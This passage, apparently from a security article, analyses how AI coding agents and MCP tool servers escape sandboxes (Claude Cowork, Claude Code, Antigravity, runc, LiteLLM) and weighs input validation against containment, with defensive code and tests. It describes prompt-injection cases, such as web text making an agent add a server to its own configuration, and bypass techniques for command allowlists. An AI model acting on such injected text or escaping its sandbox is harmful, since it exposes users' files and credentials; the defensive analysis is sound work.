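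Anthropic closed the report as informative and didn't issue a fix. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), this was because the attack depended on a flaw in Linux rather than in Cowork, and adopting the Linux fix would resolve it. When The Hacker News reported the problem, the latest version of Cowork ran sessions in the cloud by default, where the agent can't reach the user's Mac. Users who chose to run it locally were still exposed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* dates the disclosure to 23 July.

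Updating the guest's kernel fixes this flaw, but Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Accomplish AI, argues that similar flaws appear regularly in the same part of Linux, so users will often be running a kernel with an unfixed one. He and his colleagues recommend sharing only the connected folders, or at least mounting the rest read-only. If only the connected folders were shared, an attacker who became root could not reach any more files through the mount. A read-only mount of the whole disk would still expose Ana's keys but would stop an attacker from changing her startup files. The researchers also suggest stopping ordinary users in the virtual machine from creating user namespaces, tightening the seccomp filter, and preventing the kernel from loading extra modules automatically.

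Repairing the mount would not confine local tool servers. jc-aiwiki, a third party's notes on Anthropic's account of the design, reports that Cowork's original version ran the whole agent in the virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Local MCP servers moved outside too. If those notes are accurate, a user who adds a file server to Cowork can't rely on the virtual machine to limit which files that server opens.

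In the Docker finding from Pillar's research, the sandbox again shared too much, this time a connection instead of a directory. An agent that can reach Docker's socket can get around its own file limits, because those limits don't apply to containers that Docker starts for it. The fix is to block the socket unless the agent needs it. Users who do need Docker have to choose between using it and keeping the file limits effective.

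### Link races in container software

Container software has to open, create and mount files while it prepares a container, normally with more permissions than the container will have. If an attacker supplies the container's image or settings, the software has much the same problem as a file tool that receives an attacker's path.

runc is the program that Docker and many other products use to start containers. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three flaws in it in November 2025, each with a score of 7.3. All three involve `/proc`, a directory through which Linux exposes information and settings from the kernel. Some files there can change the behaviour of the whole host, so runc limits access to them.

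| Identifier | Fault | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | A link could redirect the mount that runc uses to hide a sensitive file | All known versions |
| CVE-2025-52565 | A link could redirect the mount that runc uses for the container's console | 1.0.0-rc3 and later |
| CVE-2025-52881 | An attacker could redirect runc's own writes to a different file in `/proc` | All known versions |

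Each flaw could let an attacker escape the container and control the host. CVE-2025-52881 also bypassed an earlier fix. After a flaw in 2019, runc's developers made it check that certain files it wrote to were really in `/proc`. The newer attack used a different file that was also in `/proc`, so it passed the check. The developers already knew such an attack was possible and were working on a better defence when researchers reported the flaw.

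To exploit these flaws, an attacker has to influence how a container starts, through custom mount settings. Injecting a command into a container that is already running isn't enough. If Ana starts her file server from an image she trusts, with her own `docker run` command, an attacker can't use these flaws against her. But a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building an image, can also specify mounts, so a coding agent that builds an image from a stranger's repository could be exposed.

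runc versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix all three flaws with more than 20 patches. They use `openat2` to look up paths inside the container's filesystem. At first this caused failures on busy systems, because `openat2` often returned a temporary error and runc stopped retrying after 32 attempts. Sarai measured a failure rate of around 3% in a stress test that renamed files on all 16 cores of his laptop. Allowing more retries brought the rate close to zero. A file server that adopts `openat2` would also need to allow enough retries.

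For people who couldn't update, Sarai recommended running the container's processes as an ordinary user and turning on `no_new_privs`, which blocks the first two attacks. The earlier Docker example does both. Running runc without root privileges blocks most of the third attack. AppArmor and SELinux, which add access rules on Linux, don't reliably help because the third flaw lets an attacker bypass them.

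Sarai also recommends user namespaces. This is compatible with Accomplish AI's advice, because an operator can put a container in a user namespace and still prevent the programs inside from creating more. The container's namespace limits what root can do to the host. Letting any program create one exposes more kernel code to attack, as happened in Cowork's virtual machine.

Switching from runc to other container software would not necessarily have avoided these flaws. Sarai reports that youki and crun had similar flaws, and that LXC appeared to have them too.

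### Sandboxes that are off or misconfigured

There don't seem to be any public figures on how often users leave their sandboxes off or weaken them. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover tool servers by default, which suggests that many of them run without one. But this is poor evidence, because some users put the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine.

OS-level containment can fail when the sandbox is misconfigured. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a case in Claude Code's bubblewrap sandbox, which protected one project settings file but not `.claude/settings.json` if that file didn't exist at startup, because bubblewrap had nothing to mount as read-only. Code in the sandbox could create the file and add commands that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox the next time it started. Putting an empty read-only file at that path before the sandbox starts would prevent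 this.

CodeAnt AI, the company that published Jha's research, describes a different mistake on macOS. Claude Code built a Seatbelt rule from the project's path but treated two asterisks in a directory name as a wildcard. The resulting rule allowed writes outside the project, and the mistake also changed a separate rule that protected a settings file. A sandboxed command could add a startup command to a neighbouring project's settings, and Claude Code ran it when the user later opened that project. The attack needed no link or race condition. To prevent it, the program that builds the rules must escape special characters in the path, just as a developer must escape a value before putting it in a shell command.

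Antigravity's Seatbelt profile was weak because it relied on a blocklist. Cohen and colleagues point out that the developers would have had to think of every dangerous feature of macOS to make the list complete. They recommend denying everything by default and allowing only what the agent needs.

### What counts as a boundary?

Vendors and researchers often agree on what an attack does but disagree on whether it is a vulnerability. Anthropic has rejected reports for at least three reasons: the user trusted the folder and approved the action, the attacker needed to be running code on the machine already, or the underlying flaw was in someone else's software.

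Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports that symbolic links could make approval dialogs misleading in six coding assistants, because users didn't see which file a change would really affect. Anthropic replied that this was "outside our current threat model". Users confirm that they trust a directory when they start Claude Code in it, and in Wiz's scenario they also approved the edit.

Wiz answers that consent means little if the dialog names the wrong file. Its researchers acknowledge that Anthropic's position is coherent and don't claim to have settled the question, but they note that Amazon, Cursor and Google all treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it. Wiz has the stronger case on the approval itself. A user who trusts a project has agreed to let the agent work on its files, but not to let it change a file elsewhere, and approving a dialog that doesn't name that file doesn't give that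 consent.

Anthropic's and Wiz's accounts of the symlink warning also conflict. In July 2026 Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning to the dialog in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn users before writing to sensitive files. The warning may have existed in 2.1.42 without appearing in Wiz's test, but neither company explains the discrepancy.

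Anthropic is more convincing when it argues that escaping Cowork's sandbox isn't a security issue if the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes research by the company Armadin on Cowork for Windows, in which such an attacker could run commands as root in Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network restrictions. This attacker can usually read the user's files and send them out without Cowork. The virtual machine may still be useful as a hiding place, since security software on the host may not detect what happens inside it.

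A flaw that requires local code execution can still receive a CVE number. Rapid7 lists CVE-2026-7574, in which Cowork on macOS didn't check the virtual machine's disk image for changes before starting the machine. An attacker running code as the user could alter the image and keep control of the virtual machine after a restart. Rapid7 recommends upgrading Claude Desktop beyond version 1.2278.0. The CVE number doesn't show that Anthropic changed its view, because other organisations can assign one without the vendor's agreement.

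Google and LXC's developers each set their own criteria for how seriously to treat a reported flaw. Google downgraded Pillar's two Antigravity reports because an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a malicious repository. LXC's policy is that containers without user namespaces are fundamentally insecure, so an escape from one isn't a security issue. Sarai calls that policy understandable. Operators at least know in advance which setup the developers are prepared to defend.

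Anthropic accepted CVE-2026-39861 and Jha's report, although both attacks also took place in a folder that the user had opened. In both, Claude Code changed a file outside the project without asking. Anthropic asked Jha to show how a malicious repository could realistically trigger the race, and rated the flaw high severity a day after he did. So Anthropic seems to treat an escape as a vulnerability when a stranger's content can cause it without the user approving the specific action.

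By that standard, SharedRoot should have counted. The researchers needed only a connected folder and a short message, and the user saw no prompt. Anthropic was right that the kernel flaw was in Linux, but Anthropic chose to mount the whole disk behind that kernel.

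## Which job belongs to input validation and which to containment?

Input validation can do little to protect tool servers designed to run whatever command the model writes, because almost any string is a legitimate value. For example, `date` and a command that deletes the project are both valid inputs, and whether either should run depends on what the user wanted.

### A shell tool with an allowlist

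Sun and colleagues didn't count such tools as vulnerable, because running commands is their purpose. Yet CVE-2026-7593 concerns a tool named `execute_command`, in a package named command-executor-mcp-server. The report behind that CVE, VulDB's *Sunwood-ai-labs command-executor-mcp-server 0.1.0 Command Injection* (2026), explains the apparent conflict. The tool was supposed to run only the commands on an allowlist. It compared the first word of the string with the list, then passed the whole string to a shell. In outline:

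```js
const program = command.split(" ")[0];
if (!allowed.includes(program)) throw new Error("not allowed");
exec(command, callback);
```

If the allowlist contains `ls`, the value `ls -l; date` passes the check and the shell runs both commands. The flaw is that the code enforces a weaker restriction than the developer intended.

A shell tool with no allowlist would also run `date`, but under Sun and colleagues' rule this would not count as a vulnerability. An operator comparing the two servers by their CVE records might therefore choose the less restricted one.

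The severity score is also a poor guide. NVD's *CVE-2026-7593 Detail* (2026) scores the flaw 5.5 out of 10, based on low damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the person who reported it described a full compromise of the host. When the record appeared, the developer had not responded and no fixed version existed.

OSV's *mcp-shell* describes a similar mistake in a server that started programs without a shell. The server checked only the first word of a command against its allowlist, which included `/bin/bash` by default. A caller could therefore use Bash's `-c` option to run the text that followed it as a command. That command still ran as an ordinary account named `mcpuser`, so the account's limits applied even after the allowlist failed. Version 0.6.0 fixes the flaw.

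### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

In April 2026, a larger argument began over the command that starts a tool server. For a local server, the host's configuration contains a `command`, such as `python`, and a list of arguments. MCP's development kits pass these to the operating system to start the server. The security company OX Security argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that this design is a systemic vulnerability in the kits. Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change it.

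Cantina's *how Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution* quotes the TypeScript kit's source code, which starts the program without a shell (`shell: false`), so a semicolon in the configuration has no special effect. An attacker who controls `command` can still run any program on the machine by naming it.

OX Security's evidence comes from applications that let the wrong person supply that configuration. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* and its accompanying technical article, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, describe these cases among others:

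| Product | How an attacker could supply the command | Did the machine's owner have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | Anyone could obtain a session token and submit a configuration | No |
| Letta AI | The web page offered only remote servers, but the server also accepted local ones if someone edited the request | No |
| Flowise | The command had to be on an allowlist, but `npx` was on it and has an option that runs other commands | No |
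| Windsurf | Text on a web page made the agent add a server to its own configuration | No |
| Cursor and Claude Code | The agent could propose a change to the configuration | Yes |

The kit ran the command even if the program wasn't an MCP server, and reported an error only afterwards, when the program didn't respond as a server should.

Anthropic's reply fits the last row of the table. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the company didn't consider the problem a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reason doesn't apply to the Letta AI and LangFlow cases, where the attacker wrote the configuration and the command ran on someone else's machine, so no permission prompt could have protected the machine's owner.

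Anthropic had also described the design as a "secure default" in an earlier reply, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own security product. LangChain, which makes a library built on MCP's kits, replied that application developers are responsible for checking untrusted input. A function meant to start programs has to run the commands it receives, and Python's `subprocess.run` would also run one from an untrusted source. An application that always starts the same server with fixed arguments isn't vulnerable in this way.

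OX Security doesn't separate those applications from the others when it claims more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. flyingpenguin gives 73 million downloads for the Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the kit, so the total probably counts some installations twice. A download also doesn't show that an outsider can set the command. The six live services on which the researchers ran commands are much better evidence, though they show only that this mistake occurs in real products.

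The advisory also groups different mistakes together. It lists CVE-2025-54994, the flaw in the port-lookup tool, among flaws with the same core issue. But that tool put an argument into a shell command, and changing how a host starts servers would not have fixed that flaw.

OX Security suggested several changes to the kits. One was a flag that developers would have to set before using a command from a user. It would make the risk visible to a reviewer but block nothing once set. An allowlist of program names would have failed as Flowise's did. A better proposal is to let users choose only from complete commands that the developer has already configured, because an outsider then controls neither the program nor its arguments. Cantina similarly recommends that users select an approved server by its identifier and that the platform look up the command.

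Anthropic is right that starting a program isn't a parsing flaw, but its reply about permission covers only some cases. OX Security showed that developers make this mistake repeatedly and that the kits did little to discourage it. A safer interface could have prevented many of these flaws without breaking local servers.

Anthropic later updated Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which now warns that the kit's stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and makes whoever deploys a server responsible for isolating it. An MCP proposal also requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command, with all its arguments, and ask for consent. This can help someone installing a server on their own laptop if they understand the command, but it doesn't protect a web service that accepts configurations from strangers.

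### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM is a proxy through which an organisation's applications can use many AI models. Users could add an MCP server to it by submitting a configuration, and LiteLLM ran the command on the proxy's own machine. This flaw is CVE-2026-30623. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, describe four changes, which first appeared in a stable release with version 1.83.7:

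1. An allowlist limits the command to `npx`, `uvx`, `python`, `python3`, `node`, `docker` or `deno`, plus any programs the operator adds.
2. LiteLLM rejects other commands when it reads the request.
3. It checks the command again before starting the server, which also covers configurations saved before the update.
4. Two endpoints for previewing a server now require an administrator's role.

The first three changes give little protection against a deliberate attacker. Python and Node.js run any code passed in their arguments, and `docker` can mount the host's whole disk in a new container. Dholakia and Jaffer don't mention any check on the arguments, so the weakness that defeated Flowise's allowlist seems to remain.

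The fourth change matters more. The preview endpoints started the server to test it, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) reports that anyone with a valid proxy key could use them. Safety's *LiteLLM* (2026) notes that saving a server already required the administrator's role, so after the change ordinary users could no longer run commands, though administrators presumably still could.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that CISA added this flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026, citing evidence of active exploitation. The attacker needs a key and must send a request to a network endpoint, so the exploitation isn't evidence that prompt injection against tool servers succeeds in practice. It does show the value of a sandbox, because the attacker's command ran with all of the proxy's privileges.

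The score again doesn't match the description. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) gives a score of 9.8, which normally means the attacker needs no account, but Dholakia and Jaffer write that an attacker needed a valid key.

Some vendors told OX Security that running commands inside a sandbox was harmless. OX's researchers agreed that a sandbox such as Docker can keep an attacker away from other users' data, but said the attacker can still mine cryptocurrency or use the service as a proxy. Preventing that requires limits on processor time and network access as well as on files.

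### Harm within the server's permissions

Containment does little to prevent harmful actions that a server's permissions allow. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to delete `/srv/work/drafts/old.md`, but the model passes `/srv/work/drafts/thesis.md` to the delete tool. The path is inside the allowed directory and contains no symlinks. The container has to allow the deletion because Ana wants the assistant to manage her drafts.

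A read-only mount would save the thesis but also prevent every legitimate edit. A better defence is for the delete tool to move files to a trash directory that the model can't empty. The host can also show Ana the filename before the call runs. Neither measure depends on detecting an attack, so both also protect against mistakes by the model.

Mixing two users' data is another harm of this kind. Suppose one server holds Ana's files in `/srv/work/ana` and Ben's in `/srv/work/ben`. Its process needs access to both directories, so the kernel will let it return Ben's files to Ana. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out that MCP doesn't inherently identify the user behind a request. The developer has to connect each session to an authenticated user and make the server choose the directory from that identity, not from a tool argument.

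Containment can separate Ana from Ben if the operator starts a separate process for each, with access only to that person's directory. This uses more memory and doesn't suit a server that has to combine their data. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* recommends the HTTP transport with authentication for shared servers, because stdio assumes a single trusted caller.

LiteLLM has had flaws of this kind as well. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), an outsider could open an authenticated MCP session with an arbitrary token because LiteLLM's authentication code could continue with an empty identity instead of refusing a token it failed to validate as one of its own keys. CraftedSignal, a site that collects security advisories, also lists a flaw that let users read other customers' cached responses. In both cases, the operating system would have treated the server's work as normal.

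The third harm is misuse of a credential that the server needs. Suppose a server holds a token for Ana's account on a code-hosting site, and text written by a stranger makes the model post part of a private file in a public comment. The server uses a valid token to contact an allowed host, so neither a path check nor a network rule stops the post.

Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have it. It is most effective to limit the credential itself. For example, a token that can only read one repository can't post a comment. The Model Context Protocol also forbids servers from forwarding a client's token to another service, which may wrongly trust the request because of where it came from.

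### Which defence stops which harm?

The first table covers defences in the server's code. In this table, the path check compares canonical paths, and the safe opening call is `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` or an equivalent.

| Harm | Path check | Safe opening call | Separate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a private file through an existing link | Prevents: the canonical path is outside | Prevents: the kernel refuses to leave the directory | Does nothing: the tool runs no command |
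| Reading it through a link added after the check | Limits: the attacker has to win a race | Prevents: the kernel checks as it opens the file | Does nothing: the tool runs no command |
| Command injection | Does nothing: a valid path can contain shell syntax | Does nothing: the command opens files itself | Prevents: no shell parses the value, unless the program starts one |
| Argument injection | Does nothing: an option isn't a path | Does nothing: the other program opens the files | Does nothing: the program still reads the value as an option |
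| Sending out project files | Does nothing: the server may read them | Does nothing: they are inside the directory | Limits: removes command injection as one way to do it |
| Deleting the wrong project file | Does nothing: the path is allowed | Does nothing: the file is inside the directory | Does nothing: the value is already plain data |
| Mixing two users' data | Limits: works only with a separate directory for each user | Limits: same condition | Does nothing: it doesn't identify the user |
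| Misusing a credential | Does nothing: the request involves no forbidden file | Does nothing: same reason | Does nothing: the request itself is valid |

The second table covers limits enforced by the operating system. It assumes one process for all users, a writable project directory and an account that can't read Ana's private files.

| Harm | File isolation | Network limits | Low-privilege user |
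|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a private file through an existing link | Prevents: the sandbox doesn't include the file | Does nothing: the result returns through the host | Prevents: the account can't read the file |
| Reading it through a link added after the check | Prevents: same reason | Does nothing: same reason | Prevents: the kernel checks permissions as it opens the file |
| Command injection | Limits: the command reaches only shared files | Limits: the command can't contact most hosts | Limits: the command has only this account's permissions |
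| Argument injection | Limits: options can affect only shared files | Limits: options can't contact most hosts | Limits: options have only this account's permissions |
| Sending out project files | Limits: keeps other files out of reach | Limits: allowed hosts and tool results remain | Does nothing: the account needs to read the project |
| Deleting the wrong project file | Does nothing: the directory is writable | Does nothing: deletion needs no network | Does nothing: the account needs to change the project |
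| Mixing two users' data | Does nothing: the process needs both users' files | Does nothing: the data leaves as a normal result | Does nothing: one account serves both users |
| Misusing a credential | Does nothing: the server needs the credential | Limits: the server can use it only with allowed hosts | Does nothing: the account can read the credential |

Argument injection is the only one of the four software flaws at the top of the table that none of the six defences prevents. A developer has to stop it separately, for example by refusing values that begin with a dash.

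### Which should come first?

Containment also limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet, which is the best argument for starting with it. An operator can put a server in a container without reading its code or waiting for its developer to fix it. This is especially useful for the deprecated servers that agents still install. Archestra calls a sandbox "non-negotiable" for this reason, even for a server that already passes command arguments separately and validates its input.

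A sandbox has to include whatever the server needs, which is often what the user most wants to protect. Whether a sandbox exists also depends on the operator, so a developer can't assume there is one.

With validation, a developer can fix a handler once and protect every installation that updates, without any work by the operator. The handler also has information that the kernel lacks, such as which user sent a request and whether a value should be a branch name. But the developer has to get every handler right in every release, and even a repaired check can fail, as the reference Git server's did.

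Whether to start with validation or containment should depend on who is deciding. Developers should start with validation, because they control the code but not the machine it runs on. Operators control the machine but usually can't inspect every server, so they should start with containment. For a general shell tool, both should start with containment, because validation can rule out very little when almost any command is legitimate input.

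### When two layers fail together

Suppose a path check wrongly accepts 1% of attacks and a sandbox fails to stop 5%. If these failures are independent, both layers fail for 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of attacks, or one in 2,000. The general formula is:

P(both fail) = P(check fails) × P(sandbox fails, given that the check failed)

The second factor may be much larger than 5%. If half of the attacks that pass the check do so for a reason that also defeats the sandbox, the factor is at least 0.5. Both layers then fail for at least one attack in 200, which is ten times the first estimate. This estimate is still based on random attacks, but an attacker who finds one request that passes both layers can send it repeatedly.

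A path string that nobody has resolved can be a shared cause. Suppose an operator sets the allowed directory to `/srv/work/current`, a link that normally leads to `/srv/work/v2`. The startup script uses this string both as the directory to mount in the container and as the allowed directory for the server's path check. A build script with write access to `/srv/work` changes the link to `/srv/private`. At the next start:

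1. The container software follows the link and mounts `/srv/private` in the container under the name `/srv/work/current`.
2. Inside the container, `/srv/work/current` is now an ordinary directory that contains the private files.
3. The server resolves a requested path, finds no link and correctly concludes that the file is in its allowed directory.

Both layers work as designed, but they enforce the same wrong boundary. The operator can prevent this by configuring a path whose parent directories only the operator can change. The startup script should also compare the resolved path with the expected one and stop if they differ.

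LiteLLM's second check is another example. Dholakia and Jaffer call it defence in depth, and it does catch old configurations that never went through the first check. But both checks compare the same program name with the same list, so `python` with harmful arguments passes both.

A path check and a separate user account are more independent, because the path check is code in the server, while the kernel enforces the account's permissions. Developers can test this by turning off one layer at a time. If a private file becomes readable when the path check is off, the sandbox isn't protecting that file.

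### A file server

Suppose Ana wants a server that reads and edits files in `/srv/work`, which is also a Git repository.

The server opens `/srv/work` once at startup and keeps the descriptor. Every tool takes a relative path and opens it with `openat2`, using `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`. The handler then uses `fstat` to confirm that the file is regular and has only one hard link. To save a file, it writes a temporary file in the same directory and renames it, using a descriptor for the parent directory. The delete tool moves files to a trash directory that no other tool can open. The server also refuses any path with a component named `.git`, in any letter case.

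For isolation, the server runs in a container like the earlier Docker example, with no network and an ordinary account. Ana adds one more mount:

```sh
--mount type=bind,src=/srv/work/.git,dst=/srv/work/.git,readonly
```

This makes Git's settings read-only even if the handler's test for `.git` fails. Because the directory is now a mount point, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` also stops the file tools from opening anything in it.

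The regression tests need a temporary project and a private file outside it that contains a marker word. The following test checks the `open_inside` function from earlier:

```python
import os
import pytest

def test_directory_link_is_refused(tmp_path):
    work, private = tmp_path / "work", tmp_path / "private"
    work.mkdir()
    private.mkdir()
    (private / "june.txt").write_text("MARKER")
    (work / "notes").symlink_to(private)
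    root_fd = os.open(work, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY)
    try:
        with pytest.raises(OSError):
            open_inside(root_fd, "notes/june.txt")
    finally:
        os.close(root_fd)
```

The developer should repeat this through every tool, including search and listing, because a flaw in one tool won't show up in a test of another. The full set should also cover these cases:

| Test | Expected result |
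|---|---|
| Read an ordinary project file | Succeeds |
| Write through a broken link | Fails, and no file appears outside the project |
| Read repeatedly while another process swaps a directory for a link | The marker word never appears |
| Write to `.git` or `.GIT` | Fails |
| Open the private file in the container with the server's path checks turned off | The operating system returns an error |

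The race test can miss a flaw if the swap never happens at the right moment, so passing it is weaker evidence than passing the other tests.

The model can still read every password in the project, and anything it reads goes back through the host. It can also edit a test script that Ana later runs outside the container. Only the handler's name test protects a new repository in a subdirectory.

### A Git server

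This server shows changes and creates commits in one repository. The operator sets the repository at startup, and no tool accepts a different one. Before each operation, the server runs `git rev-parse --absolute-git-dir` and confirms that Git will use the expected directory. It has no tool for creating repositories.

The tool for showing changes could look like this in outline, where `git` starts the program in the configured repository with separate arguments:

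```python
def diff(target):
    if target.startswith("-"):
        raise ValueError("not a revision")
    commit = git("rev-parse", "--verify", target + "^{commit}").strip()
    return git("diff", "--no-ext-diff", "--no-textconv", commit, "--")
```

`rev-parse` converts a branch name into a commit's hexadecimal identifier, so the second call receives a value that can't begin with a dash and stays the same even if the branch changes between the two calls. The two options stop Git from running programs configured in its settings to display changes. Tools that accept filenames put them after `--` and use `--literal-pathspecs`, because Git otherwise gives some characters in them special meanings.

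Git can still run other commands from its settings, for example when it stages a file. The container therefore mounts `.git/config` and `.git/hooks` read-only but leaves the rest of `.git` writable so Git can store commits. The operator should review the settings before the first start, since a read-only mount would also preserve a harmful command already there. The container has no network access unless the server needs to exchange commits with another machine. In that case, a proxy should hold the credential and allow connections to only one repository.

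For the tests, the developer can replace the `git` function with one that records its arguments. This example assumes that the code above is in a module named `server`:

```python
import pytest
import server

def test_option_is_not_a_revision(monkeypatch):
    calls = []
    monkeypatch.setattr(server, "git", lambda *args: calls.append(args))
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        server.diff("--stat")
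    assert calls == []
```

The last line confirms that Git never started. Other tests should use a real repository. One puts a `.git` pointer in a subdirectory and checks that no tool uses the repository it points to. Another tries to change `.git/config` from inside the container and checks that this produces an error. The operator should also check the running server's version after an update.

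Git history creates a risk that a file server doesn't have. A password deleted years ago may still be in an old commit, where the model can read it. An outsider's text may also lead the model to commit a harmful change under Ana's name. Some projects need the commands in Git's settings, for example to store large files, so the operator can't always remove them. A file server that shares the project has to protect `.git` as well.

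### A shell tool

A developer should first ask whether users need a general shell tool. If the model only has to run tests, a `run_tests` tool with no arguments exposes far less. The developer chooses the command, although what it does still depends on the test scripts.

If the tool has to accept any command, the server can limit each command's running time and output, and record the exact string. The host can ask Ana to approve each command. An allowlist for the first word of each command adds little and could give her false confidence, as CVE-2026-7593 shows.

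Isolation does most of the work. The tool runs in a container or virtual machine that exists for one session and contains a copy of the project, with no credentials. In Docker, the command could be:

```sh
docker run --rm -i \
  --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --memory 1g --cpus 1 --pids-limit 200 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/project-copy,dst=/work \
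  example/shell-tool:2.0
```

The limits on memory, processors and process count keep a command from using up the machine's resources. They would make cryptocurrency mining less profitable but wouldn't stop it. When the session ends, Ana compares the copy with her project and brings over the changes she wants. A virtual machine is the better choice if strangers can use the tool, because it doesn't share the host's kernel.

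The tests for this design should run harmless commands through the tool itself, since the command string has no check to test:

| Command run through the tool | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read a marker file outside the project copy | No such file |
| Connect to a test server that the developer controls | Fails |
| List the environment variables, after setting a fake key on the host | The fake key is absent |
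| Look for Docker's socket | No such file |
| Start 300 processes that only wait | Fails before reaching 300 |
| Run any command when the sandbox can't start | The tool returns an error and runs nothing |

The last test catches a tool that falls back to running commands directly on the host. The developer should rerun all the tests after each change to the container image or its settings, because one extra mount can undo the isolation even if the server's code stays the same.

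The command can still access everything in the project copy, and its output still reaches the model. Ana may miss a harmful line when she reviews a long list of changes, and that line will run with her permissions once it is in her own project. A flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor could let a command escape the sandbox, and the server has no other defence against that.
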